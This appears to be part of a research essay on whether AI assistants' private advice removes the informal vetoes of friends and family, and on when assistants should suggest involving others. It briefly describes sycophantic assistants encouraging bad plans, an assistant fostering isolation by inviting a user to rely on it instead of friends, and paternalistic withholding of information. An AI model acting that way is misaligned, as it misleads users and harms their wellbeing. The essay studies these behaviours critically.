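People can have close friends and relatives and still not want to discuss a particular worry with any of them. The sociologist Mario Small began studying this by interviewing stressed graduate students. His *Someone To Talk To* (2017) reports that people confide in acquaintances far more often than researchers had believed, and are more reluctant to turn to those closest to them. In a survey about the last time people had discussed something important, 45% of cases involved a confidant they did not consider personally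 important, according to an account quoted in The Dish's *Being There For A Stranger* (2015). Such confidants might be barbers, gym trainers, priests or financial advisers.

Small, Brant and Fekete (2024), in *The Avoidance of Strong Ties*, found that Americans facing personal difficulties are as likely to avoid a close friend or relative as to talk to them. According to The Society Pages' summary, respondents named up to seven people they felt close to and said whom they had talked to about recent problems. Most of the avoidance was passive, meaning it had never occurred to respondents to raise the problem with that person. Avoidance also depended on the subject, so someone might hide a failure at work from their mother but tell her about a break-up. Fear of a controlling relative could make avoidance more likely.

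The results concern personal difficulties rather than risky plans, and a spouse may hear more than the average friend. They still suggest that people would never have told their family much of what they tell an assistant. Some of the conversations that assistants displace would have been with a barber or a stranger on a plane, who would rarely have stopped a risky plan. Losing a conversation with a doctor or a financial adviser could matter much more.

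In Chicago Booth's *Think Better with Mario Small* (2024), Small describes a student who thought of her mother almost as her best friend but would not tell her about a conflict with her boyfriend. She wanted comfort and expected her mother to say that he wasn't good enough. Small suspects that a lot of avoidance is misplaced, because people overestimate how badly a sensitive conversation will go. He suggests telling the listener beforehand that you want them to listen rather than give advice. The student might then have been comforted, but she would have asked her mother to withhold her objection, which may have been the most useful thing her mother had to offer.

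Small also says in *How do we decide whom to rely on?* (Oxford University Press, 2017) that talking is probably more important than whom one talks to. This may be true of relief, which an assistant can plausibly provide, but it is much less true of an informal veto.

Few Americans seem to have no one to confide in. According to Small, reports that they were naming fewer confidants were wrong, and the average is still about three. Isolation can be much more severe elsewhere. In a study of women in rural India, 22% had no close peers anywhere and only 14% could go to a health facility alone, according to Northeastern University's *New study of rural India highlights the role of the mother-in-law*. If a woman can reach neither a friend nor a nurse, an assistant displaces nobody, though she would need a phone that her family doesn't check. An assistant also displaces nobody for some of the Americans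 who told KFF they had asked AI because they couldn't get an appointment.

Chatbots may still be a poor substitute for the missing people. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American adults who use Character.AI, a platform for chatting with invented characters. People with smaller social networks disclosed more to the chatbots and were slightly more likely to use them mainly for companionship. Among those who used them for companionship, those who disclosed more reported lower well-being. The researchers found no evidence that using chatbots for companionship weakened the link between a small network and low well-being. Unhappy people may have more to disclose, and a romantic character is a different kind of adviser from an assistant that answers questions about tablets. The study therefore gives little reason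 to keep an isolated person from asking an assistant about a risky plan, but it doesn't support the hope that chatbots make up for having few friends.

### When the veto does the harm

Some people's confidants have the power to stop a plan and bad reasons for using it. The Imagining the Digital Future Center asked people what they tell AI and nobody else. One respondent researches medications "which I can't discuss with my relatives". Another wrote only "Spousal abuse." In *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026), an interview study of people with AI companions, a participant who had had bad dating experiences said of their companion, "I know he won't hurt me". None of these comments shows whether privacy led to a better decision. The relatives of the person researching medications might be prejudiced against a treatment that works, or they might object because they know about an addiction.

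Contraception provides better evidence, because researchers have randomly varied whether a husband was involved and then measured what his wife did. Zambian law required a husband's consent until 2005, and health workers in rural areas commonly kept asking for it afterwards, so the legal veto survived as an informal one. Ashraf, Field and Lee (2014), in *Household Bargaining and Excess Fertility*, offered 749 married women in Lusaka a voucher for free contraceptives and a private appointment with a nurse. Some women received the voucher alone, needed only their own signature, and were free to tell their husbands. For the others, the researchers handed the voucher to the husband in his wife's presence, and both had to sign.

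The voucher also covered contraceptive injections, which are easier to hide than pills. The researchers expected the husband's involvement to matter most to women who wanted to avoid pregnancy for at least two years and believed their husbands wanted more children than they did.

| Women | Used the voucher: given alone | Used the voucher: given with husband | Had the injection: given alone | Had the injection: given with husband |
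|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 749 | 53% | 43% | 24% | 18% |
| 169 who wanted to wait and thought their husband wanted more children | 63% | 47% | 28% | 15% |
| 106 of these whose husband also wanted no child within two years | 65% | 39% | 30% | 9% |

Involving the husband cut use of the voucher by about a fifth, which gives husbands a stopping rate of about 0.19 for these visits. That is more than twice the rate at which the hypothetical wife stopped good plans. The need for a second signature may have put some women off, but interviews suggest that most of the drop came from women losing the chance to hide the voucher. Of the women who used a voucher they had received alone, 11% said they did so secretly because their husband would have refused. One had hidden it in the bag with her children's clothes. Secret use of this kind accounts for 60% of the difference, or up to 85% if it includes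 women who seem to have misled their husbands about the offer.

The bottom row of the table is the most surprising, because these couples agreed that they didn't want a baby soon. A husband may have objected anyway because he feared his wife would learn to hide contraception and use it later, when he wanted a child. If so, his veto increased the risk of a pregnancy that neither wanted at the time.

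Two years later, Ashraf and colleagues found no increase in separation or domestic violence among the women most likely to have benefited from privacy. But these women reported less happiness, worse health and less peace of mind than similar women whose husbands had been involved. Keeping a secret from a suspicious husband may have been a strain. The researchers call their results on overall welfare inconclusive. The results still complicate the defence of private advice, because privacy helped the women do what they wanted but may have made them feel worse.

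#### Bringing a friend

A second trial suggests that privacy is sometimes not enough. *Bring A Friend* (Anukriti, Herrera-Almanza and Karra, 2024) studied married women in rural Uttar Pradesh, India, where a mother-in-law often has more say over contraception than the husband. Defying her can be dangerous. In a national survey, about a third of both women and men agreed that a husband is justified in beating a wife who disrespects her in-laws.

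The researchers gave some women a private voucher for subsidised care at a clinic, including the cost of travel. Others received a "bring-a-friend" voucher, which was the same except that they could also offer one to any woman who came with them. A control group received neither. The private voucher increased clinic visits on average but had no effect on women whose mothers-in-law opposed contraception. The bring-a-friend voucher did help those women. Among all women given the bring-a-friend voucher, use of modern contraception was 42% higher than in the control group and pregnancy was 21% less likely. The private voucher's effects on both were smaller and could have been due to chance.

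The mother-in-law's veto depended on controlling where a woman could go, so keeping the voucher secret did little to weaken it. A companion made the trip possible. She was often a sister-in-law, whom the family may have found more acceptable, according to the University of Illinois' *Bring a friend*. Anukriti and colleagues found no backlash from families. Boston University's *Mothers-in-Law, Friends and Husbands* reports that mothers-in-law were 8 to 11 percentage points more likely to approve of family planning if their daughters-in-law received a voucher.

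Neither trial involved AI, and an assistant offers less than a voucher. It could tell a woman in Lusaka that the injection exists and is hard to detect, but she would still need a clinic that had it in stock. It could help a woman in Uttar Pradesh plan the journey but couldn't accompany her. Private advice is most likely to overcome a harmful veto when the person lacks information or confidence and can do the rest alone.

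### People who would have told nobody

If someone would otherwise tell nobody about a decision, an assistant may be the only adviser that can object. Several experiments have tested whether people disclose more to a machine than to a person.

In the best-known study, Gale Lucas and colleagues at the University of Southern California had 239 adults do a simulated clinic interview with a virtual human, an animated figure on a screen (Hatmaker, *Study shows you’re more honest with a virtual doctor*). The researchers varied whether participants believed that a person was involved. Those who thought they were talking only to a computer disclosed more openly and with less fear. Pacific Standard's *I’d Never Admit That to My Doctor. But to a Computer?* quotes the researchers' explanation, "the sense that no one is observing or judging".

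In *It's Only a Computer*, Gratch, Lucas and colleagues had a hidden human operate the figure for some participants and software run it for others, and they independently varied which of the two participants were told it was. According to the abstract, people who believed they were talking to a computer felt less resistance to disclosing and tried less hard to make a good impression. Whether a human was actually operating the figure made no difference to either. People seem to have opened up because they thought nobody was there to judge them, so it may be hard to build an assistant that people would confide in as freely and that could also alert someone who might object.

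Later studies have had mixed results. *Theory of Mind and Self-Disclosure to CUIs* (2025), an overview of research on conversational software, describes an experiment in which people were more likely to disclose shame to a voice without a body than to a human interviewer. In *Structured Exploration vs. Generative Flexibility* (2026), users of an AI diary said they had shared more than they normally would with other people, partly because they didn't want to bother their friends. But *Digital Confessions* (2024), an experiment with 286 people, found no difference between the intimacy of disclosures to a chatbot and to a human. Participants feared judgment less from the chatbot but trusted the human more, and these effects may have cancelled out. In a study of only 22 people, covered in PsyPost's *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human*, participants told a chatbot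 more when they believed it was a person.

*Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* (Alsaad, Alanezi and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite of the early result. The study asked 373 people to imagine a mental health consultation that ended with the question of whether they ever saw or heard things that others didn't. Average willingness to disclose was 4.78 with a doctor in person, 4.23 with a doctor by text and 3.85 with a chatbot. The difference between the chatbot and the texting doctor could have been due to chance, so some people may have disliked texting more than they disliked talking to a machine. Many of those assigned the texting doctor also seem to have thought they were dealing with a machine, which makes the comparison less clear, and nobody in the study had to disclose anything real.

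People probably fear judgment less from a machine but also trust it less, and the balance may vary with the subject. These experiments mostly compared machines with clinicians, interviewers or strangers. Someone might rather tell a doctor than a chatbot about hearing voices, but tell either one about a gambling debt before telling his wife. Even if most people would rather talk to a person, an assistant could be valuable to the few who would otherwise talk to nobody.

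For people who would never mention a risky plan to anyone else, an AI assistant's value depends on whether it encourages plans they would otherwise have dropped. Suppose 100 such people each have a bad plan, and 60 would carry it out without consulting an assistant. A candid assistant that talks 40% of those 60 out of it leaves 36 who go ahead. A sycophantic one that dissuades 10% leaves 54, which is still fewer than 60. But if its praise and practical help also persuade 10 of the 40 who would have dropped their plans, the total rises to 64. With these invented numbers, the sycophantic assistant does net harm if it encourages more than 6 of the 40, whereas the candid one would have to encourage more than 24.

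### Two messages that look alike

Privacy can protect a sound plan from a family's prejudice, but it can also keep a bad plan from being corrected, and an assistant has only the user's account to tell it which kind of plan it is helping with. Two women might each tell an assistant that her husband goes through her bank statements, wants to know where she has been and has started ringing her friends. Each plans to move out on Friday while he is at work, without telling anyone who might tell him, and wants help with a packing list and a bank account he can't see.

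The first woman's husband has controlled her money for years and has threatened to hurt her if she leaves. Her friends like him and might warn him. If he learned that she was planning to leave, he could stop her by force, so she is right to keep the plan secret.

The second woman's husband began checking the statements after £18,000 disappeared from their savings. She had sent it to a man she met online, who has promised to marry her and says her husband is jealous. Her husband rang her friends because he was frightened for her. If she leaves in secret, the fraudster will be the only person she still confides in.

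Neither woman has lied. The second doesn't mention the money because she sees it as a gift to someone she loves. The assistant could ask questions, but a question helps only if the two women would answer it differently. Both would say their husbands check their accounts, and both might say they feel trapped. It would be more revealing to ask each woman when her husband started checking, what happened just before, and whether anyone has asked her for money or told her to keep a secret. But a fraudster can coach the second woman on what to say, and a sycophantic assistant may well side with both women without asking.

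A sister who had known the husband for twenty years might see the difference in minutes. She could also be wrong, because a controlling man can be charming to his in-laws. The assistant would endanger the first woman if it urged both to talk to their husbands before leaving, and it would help the fraudster if it helped both leave in secret. How often it would make each mistake depends on how many such messages come from each kind of woman, which it can't learn from the messages alone.

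### Measuring the balance for one group

Private advice can help people carry out good plans that others would have blocked, and it can stop bad plans that they would have told nobody about. It can also encourage bad plans, or replace conversations in which someone would have objected with good reason. Whether it does more good than harm depends on the group. The benefits could easily outweigh the harms for women whose families oppose contraception, while the reverse could easily be true for people whom a fraudster is courting.

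The trial in Lusaka offers a model for finding out. Researchers could recruit people who say that a relative opposes a treatment they want, and ask them to write down their plans and whom they intend to tell. They could then randomly assign people to use a private assistant, to use the same assistant and get help bringing a companion of their choice, or to decide as they normally would. A year or two later, researchers would need to ask what people had done, whether they regretted it, whether anyone had punished them for it and how they felt. Satisfaction straight after the chat would be a poor measure, because someone like the woman with the online fiancé would probably be grateful for the help before she knew how her decision had turned out.

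Private advice would have proved useful if people with the assistant carried out more of the plans they still endorsed later, without more regret, violence or unhappiness. If the group with companions did even better, the benefit would have come partly from replacing a hostile confidant with a helpful one. Fewer than a quarter of the women in Lusaka belonged to the group for whom privacy should have mattered most. At that rate, researchers would have to screen about 4,400 people to find 1,000 from that group for such a trial.

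## Whether assistants should urge users to involve other people

People who worry about the loss of informal vetoes often want assistants to bring other people back into users' decisions. An assistant's efforts could range from asking a passing question to contacting someone itself.

Suppose the man with the blood pressure tablets has typed out his plan, and the assistant has replied that stopping the tablets on his own could be dangerous and that he might not feel his blood pressure rising. The table shows five ways the assistant could continue, starting with the one that involves other people least.

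| What the assistant does | How its reply might continue |
|---|---|
| Says nothing about other people | "Tiredness and swollen ankles are both common side effects. Which tablet are you on? Some cause more swelling than others." |
| Asks who else knows | "Have you told anyone about this yet? If so, what did they think?" |
| Suggests a kind of person | "Please tell someone who sees you every day. If you became confused or fainted, you might not be able to call for help." |
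| Helps him prepare the conversation | "You could start with the side effects, because your wife has seen those: 'I'm worn out all the time and I want to come off these tablets.' She'll probably ask what your doctor thinks. What would you say?" |
| Refers him to a professional | "Before you miss a dose, ring your surgery or ask a pharmacist. Tell them which tablet you take and that your ankles swell, and ask whether a different drug would suit you better." |

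The assistant could go further than the five replies in the table by contacting someone the man named in advance, such as his brother, or by alerting someone without his consent. Moving from those replies to either of these options is the biggest step in the range, because after any of the five he can close the window and nobody else will know about the fast.

The order is only rough, because some people would much rather call a pharmacist than tell their wives. For them, a referral can be the gentler suggestion.

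Asking users who else knows about their plan helps the assistant decide what to do next. If a man says "My wife thinks I'm mad," he has already heard an objection, and the assistant can ask what worries her. If he says he hasn't told her because "she'd only fuss," the assistant can suggest telling her. If a woman replies that her husband must not find out, the assistant should ask why before it suggests involving anyone.

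### What another person would add

Another person can give a view that doesn't depend on the assistant's. Ghosh, Venkit and colleagues (2026), in *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?*, point out that a chatbot usually gives one answer where a search engine would list several sources. They argue that this hides other perspectives, and that chatbots rarely signal that an answer is open to dispute. Their argument is about design, and they don't measure how much a second opinion helps. Different models also tend to make the same mistakes, so someone checking an assistant's answer about a medication may learn more from a pharmacist than from a second assistant.

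His wife also knows things he hasn't typed. If a one-sentence suggestion from the assistant leads him to tell her about the fast, she can ask about it on day three, when he may have stopped talking to the assistant.

Ludwig Franke Föyen, a psychologist at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm, told Barbier and Marchandon that it is a concern if someone turns to a chatbot instead of a parent, a friend or a professional. He thought AI could offer information and support but should not replace human relationships.

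The invented stopping rates used earlier illustrate how much a suggestion to involve other people might achieve. With only a candid assistant to consult, the man goes ahead with 60% of his bad plans. Suppose the assistant's suggestion leads him to tell his wife about a quarter of the plans he would otherwise have kept from her, and she stops one in five of the bad ones. The share that goes ahead falls only to 57%, because the suggestion prevents a bad plan only if he tells her and she stops him. If he told his wife, his brother and the pharmacist about that quarter, the share would fall to 53%.

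### Whether a suggestion is paternalistic

A 45-year-old who asks an assistant about hawthorn may feel treated like a child if it tells him to talk to his wife. It is his body, and he didn't ask for advice about his marriage.

Anthropic tries to allow for both concerns in *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The document lists fostering isolation among the things people often see as corrosive, and paternalism and moralising among those they often see as disrespectful. Anthropic also wants Claude to respect users' right to make decisions about their own lives.

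A suggestion can meet both standards if it comes with a reason and leaves the choice to the user. "Tell someone who sees you every day, because you might faint" gives the man a fact he can weigh. The suggestion becomes paternalistic if the assistant repeats it after he has said no, or refuses to tell him about the side effects of his tablets until he has spoken to his wife. Refusing to write the ten-day schedule is different, because the assistant would have the same reason to refuse if his wife approved of the fast.

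Users may also suspect that a referral is meant to protect the company, which can cite it if someone comes to harm, and sometimes they will be right. Whatever the motive, a referral that names the medication, the symptom and the question to ask is useful to the person who follows it.

### Referrals that users learn to skip

If an assistant adds "consult your doctor" to an answer about cough sweets, a user has little reason to take notice when the same words appear under his fasting plan, because they give him no information about that plan.

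OpenAI recognises part of this problem in its *Model Spec* (2025), the published guidelines for how its models should behave. In one example of a bad reply, a user asks whether to buy a stock, and the assistant says only that it isn't a licensed adviser and mentions a few general considerations. In another, the assistant begins its reply to a suicidal user with "I am not a therapist, but I encourage you to find one." In an example of a good reply, to a user who gets dizzy on standing up, the assistant explains the likely cause, lists medication among the possible reasons and suggests getting up slowly before saying which symptoms call for a doctor.

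Fewer suggestions to involve other people could do nearly as much good. In the earlier example of 1,000 plans, users still intend to carry out 120 bad plans and 760 good ones after hearing the candid assistant's advice. Suppose that when the assistant suggests telling their wives about a plan, users do so a quarter of the time, and that the wives stop 20% of the bad plans they hear about and 8% of the good ones.

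| When the assistant suggests telling someone | Suggestions made | Bad plans stopped | Good plans stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every time | 880 | 6 | 15 |
| For 80% of the bad plans and 10% of the good ones | 172 | 5 | 2 |

The selective assistant makes a fifth as many suggestions as one that makes the suggestion every time, and gets four-fifths of the benefit while stopping far fewer good plans. More than half of its suggestions concern bad plans, compared with about one in seven for the other assistant, so users would also have better reason to take notice. But it has to recognise a bad plan first, and a selective assistant that is already flattering the man about his fast is unlikely to suggest that he discuss it with his wife.

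### Driving users away

People may resist a suggestion or stop confiding in the assistant that made it. In the diary studies, smokers hid their smoking more on days when their partner pressured them. An assistant that keeps telling a man to involve his wife could similarly lead him to confide in it less. He could also switch to another assistant, which is much easier than leaving a spouse. Since many users prefer an agreeable assistant anyway, a little pressure might be enough to make him switch.

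Someone who has told nobody else about his plan loses his only adviser if he stops consulting the assistant. With a candid assistant, the suggestion in the earlier example cuts the share of bad plans that go ahead from 60% to 57%. It would do more harm than good if more than about 7% of users reacted by keeping their plans to themselves and carrying them out. For a sycophantic assistant that stops only one bad plan in ten, the threshold is about 31%, because its users lose less by leaving. An assistant that gives better advice therefore has to be more careful not to put users off.

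This is a reason to choose the wording carefully. A question is easier to ignore than an instruction. The real obstacle may be that the man doesn't know how to begin the conversation, and the assistant can offer to help with that. It can also answer his question first, so that he gets what he came for even if he doesn't intend to tell anyone.

Many people speak openly to an assistant only because nobody else is listening. Suggesting that they talk to someone preserves that privacy, but alerting someone does not, and the possibility of an alert could silence people who would never have triggered one. A company that sends alerts can reduce this effect by telling users beforehand what would trigger one, who would read the conversation and what the other person would learn. Some users will still say less, and neither the assistant nor the person it would alert can respond to a plan the user leaves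 out.

### Users with nobody safe to tell

Advising a user to "talk to your family" is dangerous if their partner would use the information to control them, and useless if they have no family. An assistant can avoid the worst of these problems by asking who already knows about the decision before it suggests anyone, and by describing the kind of person to talk to. If it suggests "someone who would be on your side even if they disagreed," the user can rule out a violent husband without having to explain.

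Referring users to a professional doesn't always help. Anthropic found that people asked Claude about immigration routes, infant care, medication doses and credit card debt. It says that Claude recommends human guidance in such high-stakes cases, but some of these users had come to Claude because they couldn't reach or afford a professional. Suggesting a free service is more useful to them, and the quality of the assistant's own answer matters more. Anthropic plans to build tests for high-stakes subjects with such people in mind.

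### When to push harder

How strongly an assistant should urge a user to involve someone else depends partly on whether the user can undo the decision. A man who regrets buying a guitar can sell it, so the assistant can reasonably help him without suggesting that he talk to his wife. But damage from a stroke can be permanent, and a bank transfer to a fraudster usually can't be reversed. If waiting would do little harm, the assistant can suggest holding off until one other person has heard the plan. It has less reason to do so if delay is dangerous, as it might be for a woman escaping a violent husband.

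Some plans depend on what someone else has said or done. If a user wants to leave his business partner over money he believes she took, the most useful person to consult may be the partner, or an accountant who can see the full financial records. A friend who has heard only the user's side would lack the same information as the assistant.

Signs of crisis justify a stronger response. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and wants a flight to Iceland the next day. The recommended reply offers no flights, suggests rest and encourages the user to talk to a mental health professional or "a trusted loved one". A rested user who asked for the same flight would get a list of fares. The trip is no more dangerous for the first user, but their judgment may be impaired, and someone who knows them could tell whether the plan is out of character.

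Users' own reasons for secrecy may be the best guide to whether an assistant should urge them to involve someone else. A woman who says her husband would hit her has given a good reason for keeping quiet, and the assistant should help her find someone safer to tell. A person who says a new online friend told them to keep the plan secret has described a common feature of fraud. If the man with the tablets says his wife would talk him out of it, the assistant could ask what she would say. He might come up with the objection himself, and if he can't answer it, he has gone through some of the argument without having it with her.

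On these grounds, the assistant should respond fairly firmly to the man's plan to fast. Stopping the tablets could do permanent harm, a week's delay would make almost no difference to him, and he has given no sign that his wife is dangerous. The assistant should tell him to speak to a doctor or pharmacist before he misses a dose, suggest that he tell his wife, and offer to help with both conversations. It shouldn't contact anyone itself, because he is an adult in no obvious crisis, and if assistants called users' wives about supplements, most users would soon stop mentioning them.

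Most alerts would also be false alarms if serious danger is rare. Suppose one conversation in 10,000 reveals a danger serious enough to justify an alert, and an automated system catches 90% of these while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. In a million conversations, it would flag 90 real emergencies and 9,999 false ones. Human reviewers could remove most of the false alarms, but only by reading thousands of private conversations in which nobody was in danger.

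### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI added a section called "Respect real-world ties" to its Model Spec in October 2025. It bars the assistant from any relationship that undermines the user's capacity or desire for contact with other people. This is a root-level rule, and OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* explain that nobody can override such rules in a conversation, including companies that build products on the model.

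In one example from that section, a user is thinking of dropping all their friends. The preferred reply suggests that the user tell the friends how they feel or talk to someone else they trust. In the reply OpenAI rejects, the assistant agrees that people let you down and invites the user to rely on it instead, much as plaintiffs in some of the lawsuits allege ChatGPT did.

OpenAI doesn't want its assistant to suggest involving other people every time. When a user feels "a little lonely tonight", the preferred reply offers to chat and mentions nobody else. In another example, a user asks how to starve themselves without others noticing. The assistant replies that starvation and hiding one's eating from others are unhealthy and offers alternatives, but it doesn't suggest telling anyone. This example is similar to the secret fast, and a stronger reply would at least have asked who else knew.

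The rules for medical, legal and financial questions are less strict than the rule on relationships. By default, the assistant should give information without definitive advice, and add a short disclaimer or recommend a professional where appropriate. Companies that build on the model can change this default.

OpenAI goes further for teenagers. In December 2025 it added principles for users aged 13 to 17. Under these principles, the assistant should encourage them to involve parents, other trusted adults or professionals when there is a credible risk, and should refuse to help them conceal harm. *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* lists encouraging offline relationships as one of the four commitments behind the principles. In August 2026 OpenAI added more detail on how its models should relate to teenagers.

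Anthropic gives Claude fewer specific instructions. Under Claude's constitution, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other good sources of support. Claude must judge when to mention those other sources. This lets it adapt to someone whose family is the problem, but when it mentions nobody, outsiders can't easily tell whether it failed to follow the guidance.

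### Trusted contacts and parental alerts

OpenAI began offering a trusted contact feature in ChatGPT on 7 May 2026. An adult user names one other adult, who has a week to accept. FINRA requires brokerage firms to ask customers for a similar contact, yet most investors in a 2024 survey said they hadn't named one. ChatGPT users have to turn the feature on in their settings, so many who might need it probably haven't.

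According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026), when automated monitoring detects that a user may be talking about self-harm in a way that signals serious danger, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify their trusted contact. It also encourages the user to reach out to that person first and suggests ways to start the conversation. Trained reviewers then examine the case, aiming to finish in under an hour. If they agree that the danger may be serious, the contact receives a short message.

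According to OpenAI's *Trusted contacts in ChatGPT*, the message gives only the general reason, that suicide came up in a worrying way, and asks the contact to check in. It includes none of the conversation. The feature covers personal accounts but not those provided by employers or universities. In separate guidance for contacts, OpenAI describes their role as checking in, listening and helping the person find more support.

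This design answers several of the objections. The user chooses the contact, so a violent husband doesn't have to be the one notified. The warning gives the user a chance to speak first, and the contact never sees the chat. But without the chat, the contact can't correct anything ChatGPT got wrong and has to start a difficult conversation knowing almost nothing about what prompted it.

The feature wouldn't help the man with the tablets, because he isn't suicidal. It probably wouldn't have covered Winters's weeks in a recliner or Wan's decision to stop her epilepsy drug either. OpenAI could let users add their own triggers. Someone who has stopped medication before and regretted it might ask ChatGPT to message his brother if he talks about doing so again. He would make that choice while thinking clearly, much as a gambler might ask a casino to turn him away. But the more triggers people added,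 the more often their contacts would get unnecessary messages.

Parents can link their account to a teenager's and receive alerts when there are signs of acute distress. The alerts go to the parent even if the teenager would have chosen a different adult. Anthropic requires users of its Claude service to be over 18, so parents have no teenage account to link, although the company acknowledges that some minors may use Claude anyway.

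Families of victims of a mass shooting in Canada have sued OpenAI in a US court, adding to the pressure on companies to alert others to dangerous conversations. Such alerts are hard to reconcile with OpenAI's guidelines, under which the assistant should not share a user's private information without explicit authorisation. A company could make an exception when a user threatens someone else's life, because the person in danger never agreed to take the risk, but that reasoning doesn't apply to someone who is risking his own health.

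### Laws on companion chatbots

New York and California have passed laws on companion chatbots, which can keep up something like a personal relationship with a user. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires operators to have a procedure for detecting suicidal thoughts and self-harm and referring users to a crisis service. Operators must also remind users at least every three hours of continuous use that they aren't talking to a human.

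California's law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026 and also requires referrals to crisis services. If operators know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break.

As passed, neither law requires a chatbot to suggest telling a friend or relative, and neither addresses risky decisions in general. It is easier to require a referral to a hotline than to a trusted friend, because a hotline is available to everyone and an inspector can check whether the number appeared on the screen. But hotline staff don't know the caller and can't see changes in his daily life, such as whether he has stopped eating.

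### Whether suggestions lead to conversations

In October 2025 OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model with help from more than 170 mental health experts. According to Search Engine Journal, the company trained the model to recognise when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the update cut replies that fell short of the company's standards for such conversations by 65% to 80%.

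That is a large improvement in what ChatGPT writes, but we can't tell from it whether any users contacted someone. A model could suggest talking to a friend at the right moment in every conversation, and users could still ignore it every time.

Evidence of what users do after such a suggestion is much harder to find. Most people in the large British trial said they had followed GPT-4o's advice, but telling a wife about a secret plan is harder than most things an assistant recommends. The case for suggestions therefore rests mainly on their small downsides and on what other people can do once they know, while the idea that suggestions change what users do remains an assumption.

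A company could test this advice on users who have agreed to take part by randomly varying whether its assistant suggests telling someone about their plans. A week later, researchers would ask users whether they had told anyone and what that person said. They would also need to check whether users had kept confiding in the assistant. About 900 people in each group would usually be enough to detect a rise from 15% to 20% in the share who told someone. Detecting a fall from 60% to 57% in the share of bad plans that went ahead would take around 4,200 people with bad plans in each group.

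A benchmark would be cheaper, because it only involves scoring replies. It should reward an assistant for leaving people out when appropriate, as well as for bringing them in. If it gave a point for every mention of family, a model could score well by sending a woman back to the husband she was escaping.

### What young adults asked for

In *I Talked to an AI Chatbot, So What's Next?*, Liu and Ishfaq (2026) asked users to design the role of AI. Between April and July 2026, they interviewed 17 young adults in the United States with mild to moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression. Each participant picked two of four situations, then sorted cards to show what the people around them should do and what a chatbot should do. Liu and Ishfaq derived eight roles for AI from the results.

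| Situation | Roles for the chatbot | What participants wanted or already did |
|---|---|---|
| Telling someone about a struggle | Prepare the user; supply material | Rehearse the conversation, make an outline, find evidence to show the family |
| A conflict with someone | Absorb anger and self-doubt; help with wording | Calm down first, then put the message in their own words |
| Learning to cope | Set up practice; step away | Role-play and feedback, with less help as skills improve |
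| Getting professional care | Help the user take an active part; bridge to a professional | Spot recurring problems, screen therapists, prepare for appointments |

Most of these roles resemble helping the user prepare for a conversation, and few participants seem to have wanted just to be told to talk to someone. One participant described asking a chatbot how to word a difficult discussion without provoking the other person, and how to get out of it if necessary. Several didn't want to send AI-written messages unedited because they wanted the words to be their own.

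The results partly reflect how Liu and Ishfaq described the situations. Participants were told that they were turning to a chatbot "not as the therapist" but for help finding and using human care, or that they didn't want it to comfort them in place of another person. Participants who wanted a chatbot instead of their friends had little chance to say so. The study is therefore better evidence of how young people would like help involving others than of how many want to involve them.

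It also describes a man who accepted a chatbot's judgment that he was in the wrong in an argument and apologised. When the chatbot agreed with him on other occasions, he became more confident and told the other person that they could ask it too.

A 22-year-old woman suggested that a chatbot should perhaps stop responding if she kept asking the same question. This would push her firmly towards other people, but it could leave her with nobody at a bad moment. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the assistant should never quit a conversation about mental health.

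The same woman had used a chatbot to research a medicine her doctor had prescribed. She later stopped taking it because she felt it wasn't working and it was spoiling her appetite. She had told her doctor she would do some research, but didn't think she had mentioned how. In the interview, she proposed letting users consent to share a particular conversation with their therapist. Three other participants had similar ideas about sharing their chat history with clinicians.

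Sharing would have let her doctor respond to her reasoning, though perhaps only after she had stopped the medicine. An assistant could make the offer earlier, when she first complains about her appetite, by writing a two-line note for her to send to the doctor. The note would ask for a different medicine, which is probably what she wanted. She could still decide not to send it, but if she did send it, the doctor would hear about the problem while she was still taking the old medicine.
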